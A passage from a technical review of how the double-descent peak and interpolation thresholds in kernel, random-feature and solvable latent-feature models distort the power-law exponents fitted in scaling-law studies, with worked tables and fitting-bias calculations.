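| 500 | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 900 | 2.00 | 10.8 |
| 990 | 2.00 | 101 |

The cutoff raises the factor by about 5% at a tenth of the threshold and by 45% at half the threshold, although the curve would not yet show a visible peak there.

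For the infinite spectrum, the excess error is (1 + a)M + a s². The rate at which M falls depends on the target. If vᵢ is proportional to i^(−(1+c)), with c below 2(1 + a), then M is proportional to n^(−c). Interpolation multiplies this power law by 1 + a without changing its exponent, so on log-log axes the signal term shifts up but keeps the same slope.

With label noise and constant g, the term a s² does not shrink with n, so the test error levels off at (1 + a)s² instead of s². A fit with a free floor can still recover the signal's exponent c, but a fit that omits the floor, or fixes it at the true noise level, will return an exponent that is too small.

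*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) calls this behaviour "tempered" overfitting, because the added error neither disappears nor grows without limit. It reports experiments with pure-noise labels and inputs spread over a sphere. With no ridge penalty, the Laplace kernel, which falls off exponentially with distance, showed tempered overfitting, while the smoother Gaussian kernel showed "catastrophic" overfitting, in which the error grows with n. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (2023) confirms that for a power-law spectrum the multiplier in the noise-dominated case is exactly the spectrum's exponent, here 1 + a.

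The effective-ridge formula explains the catastrophic case. If eᵢ = exp(−hi), the boundary between learned and unlearned directions is about 1/h directions wide at every n. The sum of tᵢ(1 − tᵢ) is therefore about 1/h, so the factor is about hn and grows in proportion to the sample size. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024) describes the same contrast in terms of the unlearned eigenvalues, which together act as a ridge penalty. Under exponential decay, their sum is too small to stop the model from fitting noise with rapidly varying functions.

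A more general test uses the ratio r, the sum of all eigenvalues after the mth divided by the next one, e₍ₘ₊₁₎. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) shows that overfitting is catastrophic exactly when m/r goes to infinity as m grows. For the power law, r is about m/a, so m/r approaches a and the cost of overfitting stays bounded. For exponential decay, r is constant, so m/r goes to infinity and overfitting is catastrophic. The same paper notes that the Laplace kernel and the ReLU neural tangent kernel both have power-law spectra on the sphere. The neural tangent kernel describes very wide neural networks, and ReLU is the activation function max(0, z).

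When eigenvalues fall more slowly than 1/i, their sum grows with p, so p matters even when it is far larger than n. Atanasov and colleagues find that g then rises as a power of n/p and reaches 1 at n = p. In the extreme case of equal eigenvalues, g = n/p. The factor changes along the whole curve, so the threshold can affect the measured slope far from the peak.

Power-law spectra seem common enough for the constant factor to matter. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) fits power laws to the spectra of two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) proves that when the inputs have a power-law spectrum, the features after a random nonlinear layer have one with exactly the same exponent.

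Approximating such a kernel with a finite number p of random features brings the peak back. For n > p, Atanasov and colleagues find that the error contains the factor 1/(1 − p/n) for any spectrum of the inputs, and that this factor multiplies both the misspecification and the noise. The finite approximation therefore shares the infinite kernel's lack of a peak only while n stays well below p.

### Triple descent and steps in the spectrum

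The earlier example of 50 strong and 50 faint features had a second, finite peak near n = 50, where its spectrum drops sharply. The formula for 1 − g explains such peaks. If the first m eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, then at n = m the fit has nearly learned the first m directions and has learned almost nothing of the others. Few directions are partly learned, so 1/(1 − g) is large.

The random-features model has such a step in its eigenvalues. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, use the fact that in high dimensions a nonlinear feature behaves like a linear function of the input plus independent noise. When p is larger than d, the linear parts produce d large eigenvalues and the noise-like parts produce p − d small ones. Test error can then peak twice as n increases, at n = d and n = p.

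The activation function decides which peak dominates, through a number r between 0 and 1 called the degree of linearity. It is the squared average slope of φ divided by the average of φ², with both averages taken over standard normal inputs. ReLU has slope 0 for half of the inputs and slope 1 for the rest, so its squared average slope is 1/4. The average of its squared output is 1/2, and r = 0.5. d'Ascoli and colleagues compared four functions with d = 100, p = 1,000 and noise variance five times the signal variance:

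| Activation function | r | Main peak in a sample sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 0 | n = p |
| ReLU | 0.5 | n = p, with little at n = d |
| Tanh | about 0.92 | both n = d and n = p |
| Linear | 1 | n = d |

The effective-ridge formula roughly reproduces this pattern. With p/d = 10, the two groups of eigenvalues are near 10r and 1 − r. These values are about 9.2 and 0.08 for tanh, and 5 and 0.5 for ReLU. If the eigenvalues within each group are treated as equal, 1/(1 − g) at n = d is about 2.4 for tanh and only 1.3 for ReLU. As n grows past d, the factor falls for tanh, leaving a bump, but keeps rising for ReLU towards the peak at n = p.

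The peak at n = d comes only from label noise and disappears when the labels are clean, while the peak at n = p also reflects the random choice of features, so it survives without noise. In the sweeps of d'Ascoli and colleagues, tanh features showed the n = d peak when the noise variance was above the signal variance. They also found both peaks in a small neural network trained on noisy labels from another network, and in a random-features model applied to shrunken MNIST images. Someone who knows only p could therefore miss a peak at n = d, which may be much closer to the sizes in their study.

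An eigenvalue spectrum with more steps can give a test error curve with more bumps. Atanasov and colleagues take 10 eigenvalues of 1, 100 of 0.01 and 10,000 of 0.00001. Even without label noise, the test error rises and falls more than once, with bumps where n is close to the size of a group. The directions that the model has not yet learned act as noise on the ones it is learning. In this example, the target puts larger weights on the later directions.

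Some kernels have this staircase shape in high dimensions. On a sphere, a kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs gives nearly equal eigenvalues to all polynomials of the same degree. There are about d linear polynomials and about d²/2 quadratic ones, so the steps come near n = d and n = d²/2. *Large Dimensional Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that product kernels, which multiply together one kernel per coordinate, have the same staircase. Their learning curves show plateaus and several descents. With d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the second step would be near n = 307,000. A sweep from 1,000 to 100,000 samples would lie between the two steps, so its slope would describe only that part of the curve. Measured image spectra are smoother, so this example is more a warning about idealised inputs than a prediction for real images.

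Mixed data can also create a step. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* splits a training set of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images into two groups and shrinks the pixel values of the second. When the number of features p varies with n = 500 samples, the usual peak stays at p = 500, and an additional peak appears where p equals the number of samples in the first group. This additional peak moves as the mixing proportion changes. A data set that combines sources of very different scale may therefore have a threshold that cannot be predicted from its total size alone.

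### Plotting the error against the norm

The peak depends on using n or p as the horizontal axis. *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead plots test error against the squared ℓ2 norm of the fitted weights, as a measure of model capacity, and the double-descent shape disappears.

In a feature sweep, the norm grows as p approaches n, becomes very large at the threshold, and shrinks as p increases further. The curve of error against norm therefore runs to the right and then doubles back. The error has the classical U shape while p < n, then falls with the norm, almost along a straight line, once p > n. The points that form the peak in a plot against p lie at the far right, where error and norm are both large.

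The earlier example of linear regression, with p = 100, s² = 1 and |b|² = 10, shows the same folding in a sample sweep:

| n | Average squared norm | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 90 | 19.0 | 11.0 |
| 110 | 21.1 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 11.0 | 1.0 |

For n > p, the excess error equals the squared norm minus |b|², because all the extra norm comes from fitting noise. For n < p, Wang and colleagues show that the excess error and the squared norm follow a hyperbola.

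They also report that, at equal norm, the model with more features than samples has the lower error. Their random-features experiments support this, but their formulas for linear regression with equal variances imply the opposite. At a squared norm of 11, the excess error is 1 with fewer features than samples (n > p) and about 5.6 with more (n < p). The advantage of extra features therefore depends on the model and does not follow in general from measuring capacity by the norm.

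Plotting error against the norm does not change the error itself, so a model trained at n = p is just as bad on the new plot. The norm is also known only after training, and it depends on the labels and their noise, so it cannot replace n or p in a forecast for a larger run. Wang and colleagues write the error as a constant times a power of n and a power of the norm, and find that the exponent on the norm can be positive or negative, which is a further difficulty. They do not claim that the norm is the best measure of capacity. For someone fitting an exponent to n or p, the norm is mainly useful as a diagnostic, since a sharp rise in it partway through a sweep suggests that the sizes are approaching a threshold.

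## Solvable scaling models: the power laws on each side of the threshold

Scaling studies fit power laws in both n and p, so a useful theory needs a formula for the test error as a function of both. Theorists have built models simple enough to have such a formula. In the best known of these, the error falls with the same exponent in n and in p, and the peak at n = p separates the two power laws. Later models change the exponent on one side of the peak or move the peak away from n = p. Both changes affect which sizes to include in a fit.

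### Latent features and random projections

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the covariance eigenvalues of CIFAR-10 photographs and of Wikipedia text fall roughly as a power law from about the tenth onwards. For the photographs, this power law cannot extend past 3,072 eigenvalues, the number of pixel values in an image. Random ReLU features extend it further, but random linear features do not, because they are weighted sums of the same 3,072 pixel values.

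Their model produces a long power law without nonlinear features. Each input consists of M latent features, which are independent normal variables with variances eᵢ = i^(−(1+a)) for i = 1 to M. (From here on, M means this number, not the missed signal.) The label is a weighted sum of all M latent features, with random weights of variance 1. The trained model uses p features, each a random weighted sum of the latent features, and fits n samples with the minimum-norm solution. Because p is below M, the model has fewer features than the target needs and is always misspecified.

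For n > p, the error follows from earlier results. Let R(p) be the variance of the part of the label that the best weighting of the p features leaves unexplained. All the variables are normal, so this part is independent of the features and acts exactly like label noise of variance R(p). Linear regression with that much noise has an excess error of R(p) p/(n − p) when n and p are large, and the unexplained part adds R(p), for a total of R(p)/(1 − p/n).

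To find R, consider the opposite extreme, a fit to n samples with unlimited features. This fit recovers only the part of the target that lies in the span of n random vectors, the training inputs. A fit with p random features and unlimited data recovers only the part in the span of p random vectors, so one function R covers both cases. The effective-ridge formula supplies it. Latent feature i contributes variance eᵢ to the labels, so the missed signal is

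Σ eᵢ(1 − tᵢ)² = k Σ tᵢ(1 − tᵢ) = k n(1 − g).

Dividing by 1 − g leaves R(n) = n k, where the effective ridge k solves n = Σ eᵢ/(eᵢ + k). For a power-law spectrum, roughly n eigenvalues must lie above k, so k falls as n^(−(1+a)) and R(n) falls as n^(−a).

Maloney and colleagues also solve the case n < p with finite p and find the mirror image of the case n > p. Without label noise, the complete formula is

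error = R(p)/(1 − p/n) when n > p,

error = R(n)/(1 − n/p) when n < p.

Far from the threshold, the error depends only on the smaller of n and p. As n increases with p fixed, the error falls as n^(−a) while n is much smaller than p, then levels off at R(p) once n is much larger. R(p) itself falls as p^(−a). The solvable model was designed to reproduce this pattern of a power law followed by a plateau, which researchers had already measured in language models.

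The error peaks between the two regimes even without label noise. The latent features that the p random sums fail to capture act as noise, as in the random-features model of Mei and Montanari, and the fit amplifies them near n = p. The error starts rising well before the threshold. Below the threshold, it is proportional to n^(−a)/(1 − n/p), which is lowest at n = ap/(1 + a). More data therefore starts to increase the error at half the threshold when a = 1, and at 23% of the threshold when a = 0.3.

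Simulations with M = 6,000 and a = 1 matched the formula closely, although single runs scattered widely when n or p was about 10 or less. With the best ridge penalty, the peak disappears and the simulated error is close to a constant times (1/n + 1/p)^a. Maloney and colleagues therefore regard double descent as an artefact of leaving out regularisation.

### Exchanging n and p

Swapping n and p does not change the error the formula gives. *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (Zhang, 2024) solves the model for every ridge penalty, whereas Maloney and colleagues had solved it exactly only for a penalty of zero. Zhang shows that the symmetry holds at every penalty, provided the labels contain no noise, by matching sets of diagrams, a method borrowed from quantum field theory.

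A short matrix calculation gives the same result. Let S be the diagonal matrix of the latent standard deviations √eᵢ. Each training input is S times a vector of standard normal numbers. Let G be the sum of the outer products of these n vectors with themselves, and let U be the same sum for the p random vectors that define the features. For a ridge penalty λ, the error averaged over the true weights is the sum of the squared entries of

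λ S (λI + G S U S)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The transpose of this matrix is λ S (λI + U S G S)⁻¹, which is the same expression with G and U exchanged. Transposing a matrix does not change the sum of its squared entries. Since G and U differ only in how many random vectors they contain, exchanging n and p leaves the average error unchanged.

Samples and features play the same role in this model because each supplies one random direction in the latent space. A feature sweep at n = 1,000 traces the same curve as a sample sweep at p = 1,000, and the exponents for data and parameters are equal. If the exponents measured in a study clearly differ, the difference comes from something the model does not include.

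Label noise breaks the symmetry, since noise comes with samples and not with features. Maloney and colleagues find that noise of variance s² adds

s² (a + n/(p − n)) when n < p,

s² p/(n − p) when n > p.

With a = 1, the extra error is 2s² when a model has twice as many features as samples, and s² when it has twice as many samples as features. Both expressions depend only on the ratio n/p, so this part of the error does not shrink when n and p grow in proportion.

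### When the features can express the whole target

So far p has been smaller than M. Once p exceeds M, some features are weighted sums of the others, so the rank of the feature matrix stays at M and the threshold for n becomes M. The model can then express the target exactly, so without label noise the error reaches zero at n = M and there is no peak.

The error falls toward zero as n approaches M, which distorts the power law well before n reaches M. With a = 1, M = 1,000 and very large p, the effective-ridge formula gives an error about 8% below the pure power law at n = 100, 45% below at n = 500 and 88% below at n = 900. An exponent fitted over this range is too large, whereas one fitted at values of n just below a peak is too small.

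With label noise, the peak returns at n = M. Beyond that point the noise error is s² M/(n − M), which falls as 1/n regardless of the spectrum. Maloney and colleagues confirmed this change of slope in simulations with M = 1,000 and a = 2.33. After the change, error falls more slowly than before if a is greater than 1 and faster if a is less than 1. They suggest that an unexplained switch to a slope of 1 in a real system could mean that n and p have both passed the number of latent features.

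*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) finds the same two laws in a model of last-layer fine-tuning, in which a pretrained network supplies the features and training adjusts only the final linear weights. The p features have a power-law spectrum, and the target is a weighted sum of them plus noise. Some inputs have much noisier labels than others, but only the average noise variance affects the error from training, as long as that average is finite. In a sample sweep, the error falls as n^(−a) for n < p, peaks near n = p, and falls as s² p/n for n much larger than p. Levi's simulation shows all three parts, with noise of standard deviation 0.001 and a ridge penalty of 10⁻⁹.

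The next table applies the formulas to both situations, with a = 1 and p = 1,000. In the middle column, the target depends on infinitely many latent features and the labels have no noise. In the right column, the model's features are the 1,000 latent features themselves and the noise variance is 0.0001.

| n | Excess error, target beyond the features | Excess error, target within the features |
|---|---|---|
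| 100 | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| 500 | 0.0098 | 0.0029 |
| 900 | 0.027 | 0.0013 |
| 990 | 0.25 | 0.010 |
| 1,100 | 0.027 | 0.0010 |
| 2,000 | 0.0049 | 0.00010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0027 | 0.000011 |

The columns are similar at n = 100 but very different past the threshold. From n = 2,000 to n = 10,000, the error falls by a factor of nine in the right-hand column and by less than half in the middle one, where it is approaching a plateau. The peak is also much narrower in the right-hand column. Noise makes up about 7% of that column's error at n = 500, about three quarters at n = 900, and nearly all at n = 990.

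Subtracting the plateau makes the two cases more alike. For n > p, the error in the middle column is R(p) + R(p) p/(n − p), and the second term falls as 1/n when n is large. A fit with a free floor can therefore return an exponent near 1 for n > p in both cases. That exponent describes how noise averages out and does not depend on a.

A fitting window that spans the threshold contains two power laws and a peak. With a = 0.3, ten times the data halves the error well below the threshold, while well above it the same increase cuts the error in excess of the floor to a tenth. Dropping the visibly raised points near n = p removes the peak, but the fit still mixes the two exponents.

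### Sparse features: two exponents and a different threshold

In *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, Sous and Winer (2026) change the latent features so that most of them are zero in most samples. Latent feature j is non-zero with probability j^(−(1+a₁)), and its value is then plus or minus j^(−(1+a₂)/2). Its variance is the probability times the squared value, or j^(−(a₁+a₂+2)). One of their examples is the word "pheochromocytoma", a rare tumour, which appears in hardly any text but is very informative where it does. As before, the labels are a noiseless weighted sum of all the latent features, and the model fits the labels using p random sums of those features.

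If a₁ is zero or negative, even the rarer features appear often enough that sparsity has little effect. The error then falls as min(n, p)^(−(a₁+a₂+1)), as in the dense model of Maloney and colleagues.

If a₁ is positive, the training set leaves many features out. Feature j appears about n j^(−(1+a₁)) times in n samples. That count drops below one near j = n^(1/(1+a₁)), and most features further down the list never appear. For large n, the expected number of features that appear at least once is

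K(n) = Γ(a₁/(1+a₁)) n^(1/(1+a₁)),

where Γ is the gamma function. With a₁ = 1, this is √(πn), so 10,000 samples contain about 177 different features. To see twice as many, the experimenter needs four times the data.

A training set contains no information about the weight of a feature that never appears in it. When p is very large, the error is therefore the total variance of the unseen features, which falls as K(n)^(−(a₁+a₂+1)), giving an exponent of (a₁+a₂+1)/(1+a₁) in n. When n is very large and p limits the error, rarity no longer matters and the error falls as p^(−(a₁+a₂+1)). The data exponent is therefore the parameter exponent divided by 1 + a₁. With a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.3, the values in Sous and Winer's experiments, the predicted exponents are 1.15 for data and 2.30 for parameters.

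The threshold moves to p = K(n). Only K(n) latent features are non-zero in the training set, so the n inputs span at most K(n) dimensions. Since the labels are an exact weighted sum, about K(n) random features are enough to fit them all. The peak again follows the rank of the data matrix, which is limited here because the samples repeat the same few features. With a₁ = 1 and n = 10,000, the peak is near p = 177 rather than at p = 10,000.

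Sous and Winer tested the theory by computing minimum-norm fits over a wide range of n and p. They multiplied each error by p^(a₁+a₂+1) and plotted it against n^(1/(1+a₁))/p. The points from all sizes fell on a single curve, a result physicists call a scaling collapse. The curve peaks sharply where K(n) equals p, at a horizontal coordinate of 1/Γ(a₁/(1+a₁)), which is 0.56 when a₁ = 1.

The dense model's error curves collapse in the same way. If R(n) = C n^(−a) and u = n/p, then the error multiplied by p^a is C/(u^a (1 − u)) for u < 1 and C/(1 − 1/u) for u > 1. Both expressions depend on n and p only through u. When curves collapse, one measured curve is enough to predict the shape of all the others, including the position and width of the peak.

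The fitted exponents agreed less well with theory than the collapse did. Sous and Winer fitted straight lines on log-log axes to the last six sizes of each sweep. One shared exponent for the sparse feature sweep and two sweeps on dense data was 2.0, while theory predicts 2.30. The sparse sample sweep gave 1.11, close to the predicted 1.15. They attributed the remaining gap to finite sizes and possibly to the nearby peak.

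The formula for K(n) makes the peak a plausible cause of the shortfall. The sparse feature sweep used n = 50,000, which puts its threshold near p = 396, and its largest model had p = 256, about 65% of that value. The sparse sample sweep used p = 16,000 and K(n) stayed below 64, far from the threshold. The fitted exponent pools three sweeps, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the shortfall.

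The gap between the two exponents was smaller with ReLU features but did not disappear. An exact solver gave 1.25 for the pooled sweeps and 1.10 for the sparse sample sweep, and an iterative solver gave 1.5 and 1.2. Both solvers are meant to find the same minimum-norm fit, so the difference between 1.25 and 1.5, which is as large as the effect under study, probably comes from the choice of sizes, the number of runs or incomplete convergence.

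Sous and Winer leave label noise to future work. Noise would prevent an exact fit at p = K(n), because two samples containing the same features could have conflicting labels. But the small singular values that cause the peak depend only on the inputs, so a peak near K(n) should remain.

A simple language model has the same threshold. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model that predicts each word from the one before it, using p fixed random features per word. Once p reaches the number of different words that occur as contexts in the training text, the model can match every observed frequency of word pairs. WikiText-2, one of the paper's two text collections, has about 2.05 million tokens but a vocabulary of only 33,277, so the threshold is at most about one sixtieth of n. The paper measures error on the training text, relative to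 the best unrestricted fit, which cannot show a peak in test error. The result therefore supports Sous and Winer's way of locating the threshold but gives no information about the height of the peak.

Enoch and Dohmatob's text data also raise doubt about how far the sparse model applies to language. Word frequencies follow a power law in rank, with an exponent that corresponds to 1 + a₁. They measure an exponent of about 0.94 in both collections, which would make a₁ slightly negative. In that range, Sous and Winer's model has equal exponents for data and parameters. However, words are only the simplest features of a text, and rarer features such as phrases or facts may have a steeper distribution.

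### Which combinations of n and p to train

What a fit can recover depends on the sizes chosen. Usually p is held fixed and n varied, or the reverse. In the dense model, any such sweep that extends far enough crosses n = p, so the error follows one power law before the peak and another law or a plateau after it. Only sizes well below the threshold give the exponent a, and even there the factor 1/(1 − n/p) bends the curve slightly.

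The alternative is to increase n and p together with n/p fixed at some ratio u. Substituting n = up into the dense formula gives

error = C n^(−a)/(1 − u) when u < 1,

error = C u^a n^(−a)/(1 − 1/u) when u > 1.

In both cases the error is a constant times n^(−a), so the points lie on a straight line of slope −a on log-log axes. The peak raises this line but doesn't change its slope. The error is twice what unlimited features would give at u = 0.5, and ten times that baseline at u = 0.9. At u = 20 the factor 1/(1 − 1/u) is only 1.05.

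The ratio n/p has to stay fixed, because keeping the difference fixed does not work. If n is always 100 less than p, then 1 − n/p equals 100/p, and the error is proportional to n^(1−a) at large sizes. With a = 0.3, the error would rise as the models and datasets grew. The ratio also cannot be exactly 1, because every point on the path would then be at the peak, where results vary widely from run to run.

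Label noise adds an error that depends only on n/p, so along the fixed-ratio path it raises the floor by a constant. With a = 1 and u = 0.5, the test error levels off at 3s² instead of s². Recovering a then requires fitting the floor as a free parameter, as with kernel regression on noisy labels. A larger u shrinks the extra floor, to about 5% of s² at u = 20.

In the sparse model, a fixed ratio n/p no longer keeps a constant distance from the peak, because the number of features seen, K(n), grows more slowly than n and so falls behind p. With a₁ = 1, K(n) = p when n = p²/π. A path with n = 20p crosses this threshold at about p = 63 and n = 1,260, and a path with n = 1,000p crosses it at about p = 3,100 and n = 3.1 million. In Sous and Winer's example, the exponent along such a path would be near 2.30 before the crossing and near 1.15 after it, with the peak in between.

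In the sparse model, the path that stays clear of the peak has n proportional to p^(1+a₁), so when a₁ = 1, doubling p requires four times the data. This path also reduces the error with the least compute, because the shortages of data and features contribute to the error in a fixed proportion along it. Sous and Winer take compute as n × p times the smaller of n and p, which is the compute needed to solve the least-squares problem directly. For a₁ = 1, sixteen times the compute then allows twice the features and four times the data. In their plots, each model size comes closest to the best achievable error just past its peak. A study that trains only compute-efficient combinations without regularisation may therefore stay near the threshold at every scale, and its fitted exponent will be reliable only if its distance from the threshold also stays constant.

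The right path depends on how the threshold grows, which a researcher can measure on small models by finding the n at which the unregularised test error peaks for several values of p. The slope of log n against log p should be 1 under the dense model and 1 + a₁ under the sparse model. If the peak stops moving as p increases, the extra features are redundant and the rank has reached its limit.

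## What the peak does to a fitted exponent: calculations and simulations

A peak near the small end of the fitting window makes the fitted exponent too large, and a peak near the large end makes it too small. The size of the error depends on the distance from the threshold, the range of sizes and the fitting method. No published study seems to have measured this bias directly by fitting power laws to curves of known exponent while moving the window past the peak. Results below without a named source are therefore calculated from the exact formulas.

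### Local exponents on each side of the threshold

Above the threshold, linear regression has an average excess error of s² p/(n − p − 1). Only n varies in a sample sweep, so minus the slope of log error against log n is

n/(n − p − 1).

For large p, the local exponent is about 2 at n = 2p, 1.25 at n = 5p and 1.11 at n = 10p, and it approaches the true exponent of 1 as n grows. Measuring the slope at n = 2p therefore gives about twice the true exponent, even though the curve falls smoothly and shows no peak at the sizes measured.

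This excess slope appears only on new inputs. Liao and Mahoney also calculate the in-sample error, the average squared gap between the model's predictions and the noiseless labels at the training inputs. For n > p it is s² p/n, an exact power law right down to the threshold. Noise adds s²/σᵣ² to the squared weight error along direction r, but the training inputs have an average squared component of σᵣ²/n in that direction. The σᵣ² cancels when these are multiplied, so each of the p directions contributes s²/n to the error, however small σᵣ is.

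Below the threshold, the missed signal |b|²(1 − n/p) falls as n grows, with local exponent n/(p − n). The noise term s² n/(p − n − 1) rises, with local exponent −(p − 1)/(p − n − 1), which is about −1 at small n and −2 at half the threshold. The exponent of the total error is the average of these two, weighted by each term's share of the error. In the earlier example with p = 100, s² = 1 and |b|² = 10, it is 0.49 at n = 50, about zero at n = 68 and −9.2 at n = 90.

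Features of equal variance give no power law below the threshold, so that example has no true exponent to compare with. The dense latent-feature model of Maloney and colleagues does have one. Its error for n < p is proportional to n^(−a)/(1 − n/p), and the local exponent is

a − n/(p − n).

The local exponent is too high by 1/(k − 1) when n is k times the threshold (n = kp), and too low by the same amount when n is the threshold divided by k (n = p/k).

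| Distance from threshold | Linear regression, n > p (true exponent 1) | Dense model, n < p (true exponent 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.0 | −1.7 |
| 2 times | 2.0 | −0.70 |
| 5 times | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 10 times | 1.11 | 0.19 |
| 20 times | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| 100 times | 1.01 | 0.29 |

The same absolute shift causes a larger relative error in a small exponent. To get within 5% of the true exponent, a researcher must stay a factor of 21 above the threshold in the linear case, but a factor of about 68 below it in the dense model with a = 0.3.

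Fitting over many sizes reduces the peak's effect on the exponent but does not remove it. With seven sizes, each double the last, a least-squares line through the logarithms gives an exponent of 1.14 instead of 1 from 2p to 128p, and 0.24 instead of 0.3 from p/256 to p/4 in the dense model. The error falls at every step in both windows, and R², the share of the variance that the line accounts for, is 0.994 in the first and 0.98 in the second. A high R² is therefore poor evidence that a window is unaffected by the peak.

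Feature sweeps behave the same way, with n and p exchanged. For random features, *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) finds that the error just past the threshold scales as 1/(p/n − 1), which corresponds to a local exponent of p/(p − n).

### One raised point in a straight-line fit

Often only one size in a sweep is close to the threshold. Its effect on the line has a simple formula. Let xᵢ be the distance of log nᵢ from the average log n, and yᵢ the log error at that size. The least-squares slope is Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ². Raising the log error of one point by d, at distance x from the centre, changes the slope by

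x d / Σ xᵢ².

The exponent is minus the slope, so it changes by the same amount as the slope but in the opposite direction. A raised point left of centre makes the line fall more steeply, and one right of centre flattens it. A raised point at the centre, where x is zero, moves the line up without changing its slope.

Suppose a fit uses seven sizes, doubling from 1,000 to 64,000, and one error is ten times too high. In base-10 logarithms, d = 1, neighbouring sizes are 0.301 apart, and Σ xᵢ² is 28 × 0.301², or 2.54. Raising the second point, where x is −0.602, increases the exponent by 0.602/2.54, or about 0.24, and raising the sixth decreases it by the same amount. Raising the middle point does not change the exponent but lifts the whole line by d/7, which multiplies the prefactor A by 10^(1/7), an increase of about 39%.

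Suppose the true exponent is 0.5, so that halving the error takes four times the data. Raising the second point changes the fitted exponent to 0.74, and halving the error then appears to take 2.6 times the data. Raising the sixth point instead changes the fitted exponent to 0.26, and halving the error appears to take 14 times the data.

Extrapolation turns these shifts into large forecast errors. Over a hundredfold increase in data, an exponent error of 0.24 multiplies or divides the forecast by 100^0.24, or about 3. The raised point also moves the line up or down within the window. The next table includes both effects for a forecast at 6.4 million samples, a hundred times the largest size.

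| Raised size | Change in exponent | Forecast error ÷ true error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.36 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | +0.24 | 0.28 |
| 4,000 | +0.12 | 0.63 |
| 8,000 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 16,000 | −0.12 | 3.1 |
| 32,000 | −0.24 | 6.8 |
| 64,000 | −0.36 | 15 |

A peak distorts forecasts more at the large end of the fitted range than at the small end. At the small end, it makes the fitted line too steep and the forecasts too optimistic, but it also raises the line overall, which partly offsets the error. At the large end, it makes the line too shallow and raises it, and both changes make the forecasts too pessimistic. This case is also more awkward in practice, because the largest runs are expensive and researchers least want to discard them.

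A tenfold bump is realistic for an unregularised fit. In the dense model, the factor 1/(1 − n/p) reaches 10 at n = 0.9p. The factor also raises the error at neighbouring sizes, which the single-point formula ignores. If the largest of the seven sizes is at 0.9p, the full curve lowers the exponent by 0.42, compared with 0.36 from the raised point alone. With a = 0.3, the fitted exponent would be negative and a researcher would notice, but a distorted exponent that is still plausible could be missed.

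### Fitting a floor as well

Real data usually need a floor E added to the power law, but near a threshold the floor can make the estimated exponent much worse. It lets the fitted curve flatten as n grows, and the sides of a peak also flatten, for a different reason.

Three sizes in constant ratio r are enough to show this. If the errors are E₁, E₂ and E₃, then subtracting neighbours cancels the floor, and the exponent is

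c = log((E₁ − E₂)/(E₂ − E₃)) / log r.

Above the threshold, linear regression has excess errors of s², s²/3 and s²/7 at 2p, 4p and 8p samples. A straight line fitted to their logarithms gives an exponent of 1.40. Fitting the formula with a free floor gives 1.81 and overestimates the floor by 0.067 s². At 10p, 20p and 40p samples, the two exponents are 1.06 and 1.12. The true asymptotic exponent is 1, so the free floor roughly doubles the bias in both cases.

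Below the threshold, adding a free floor to the fit can turn an underestimate of the exponent into an overestimate. In the dense model with a = 0.3, a straight-line fit to the errors at n = p/16, p/8 and p/4 gives an exponent of 0.14, less than half the true value. Fitting the same three errors with a free floor gives an exponent of 1.51, five times the true value, and a floor nearly twice as high as the plateau the model would reach with unlimited data. The fitted curve predicts that the error has almost stopped falling, but the actual error would rise to the peak and then fall to that plateau.

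The extra points in larger sweeps limit such extreme results, but the exponent and the floor can still trade off against each other. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) therefore treats the fitting algorithm as part of the estimate. When several sets of constants achieve the same fitting loss, the optimiser determines which set is returned. Two people could thus fit the same errors with the same formula and report different exponents, even without a peak.

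### Averages, robust losses and coarse grids

Most studies train several models per size and average their results before fitting. The choice of average determines the height of the peak at n = p but hardly matters far from that threshold.

Averaging over more runs makes the fit worse, because the ordinary mean error where samples equal features grows roughly in proportion to the number of runs. Going from 10 runs to 100 tends to raise the plotted bump tenfold. If the bump is at the second of seven sizes, each double the last, the extra runs raise the fitted exponent by another 0.24.

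The median and the mean logarithm avoid this, but they still show a real peak. In the earlier case of p = 100 and s² = 1, a typical error at n = p is about 340, whereas the trend s² p/n would be 1. The peak is therefore 2.5 above the trend in base-10 logarithms, enough to shift the exponent by 0.6 when it is at the second position. Fitting one line to all the separate runs does not remove this effect, because with equal numbers of runs at each size it gives exactly the same line as fitting the mean logarithms.

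A robust loss limits the influence of an outlier. The Huber loss, for instance, grows quadratically for small residuals but linearly for large ones. If it becomes linear at a residual of 0.1 in log error, a tenfold bump on the second of seven otherwise perfect points has the same effect as a bump of 0.14 in log error, and the exponent shifts by 0.03 instead of 0.24. A hundredfold bump also shifts it by 0.03.

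A robust loss protects the fit against an outlier at a single sample size, but not against the consistent bend along the smooth flank of a peak. In the window from 2p to 128p, no point lies more than 0.1 from the fitted line, so this Huber loss gives the same exponent as least squares, 1.14.

Published papers often omit the details needed to judge these effects. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, finds that over half of the papers it covers describe their fitting procedure incompletely or not at all, and many omit the optimiser or the loss function. Of those that report a loss, some use Huber and others squared error. This choice matters because a size near the threshold is an outlier, and *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a second survey, repeats earlier findings that different losses can give substantially different fits when the data contain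 outliers and that some methods are highly sensitive to their starting values.

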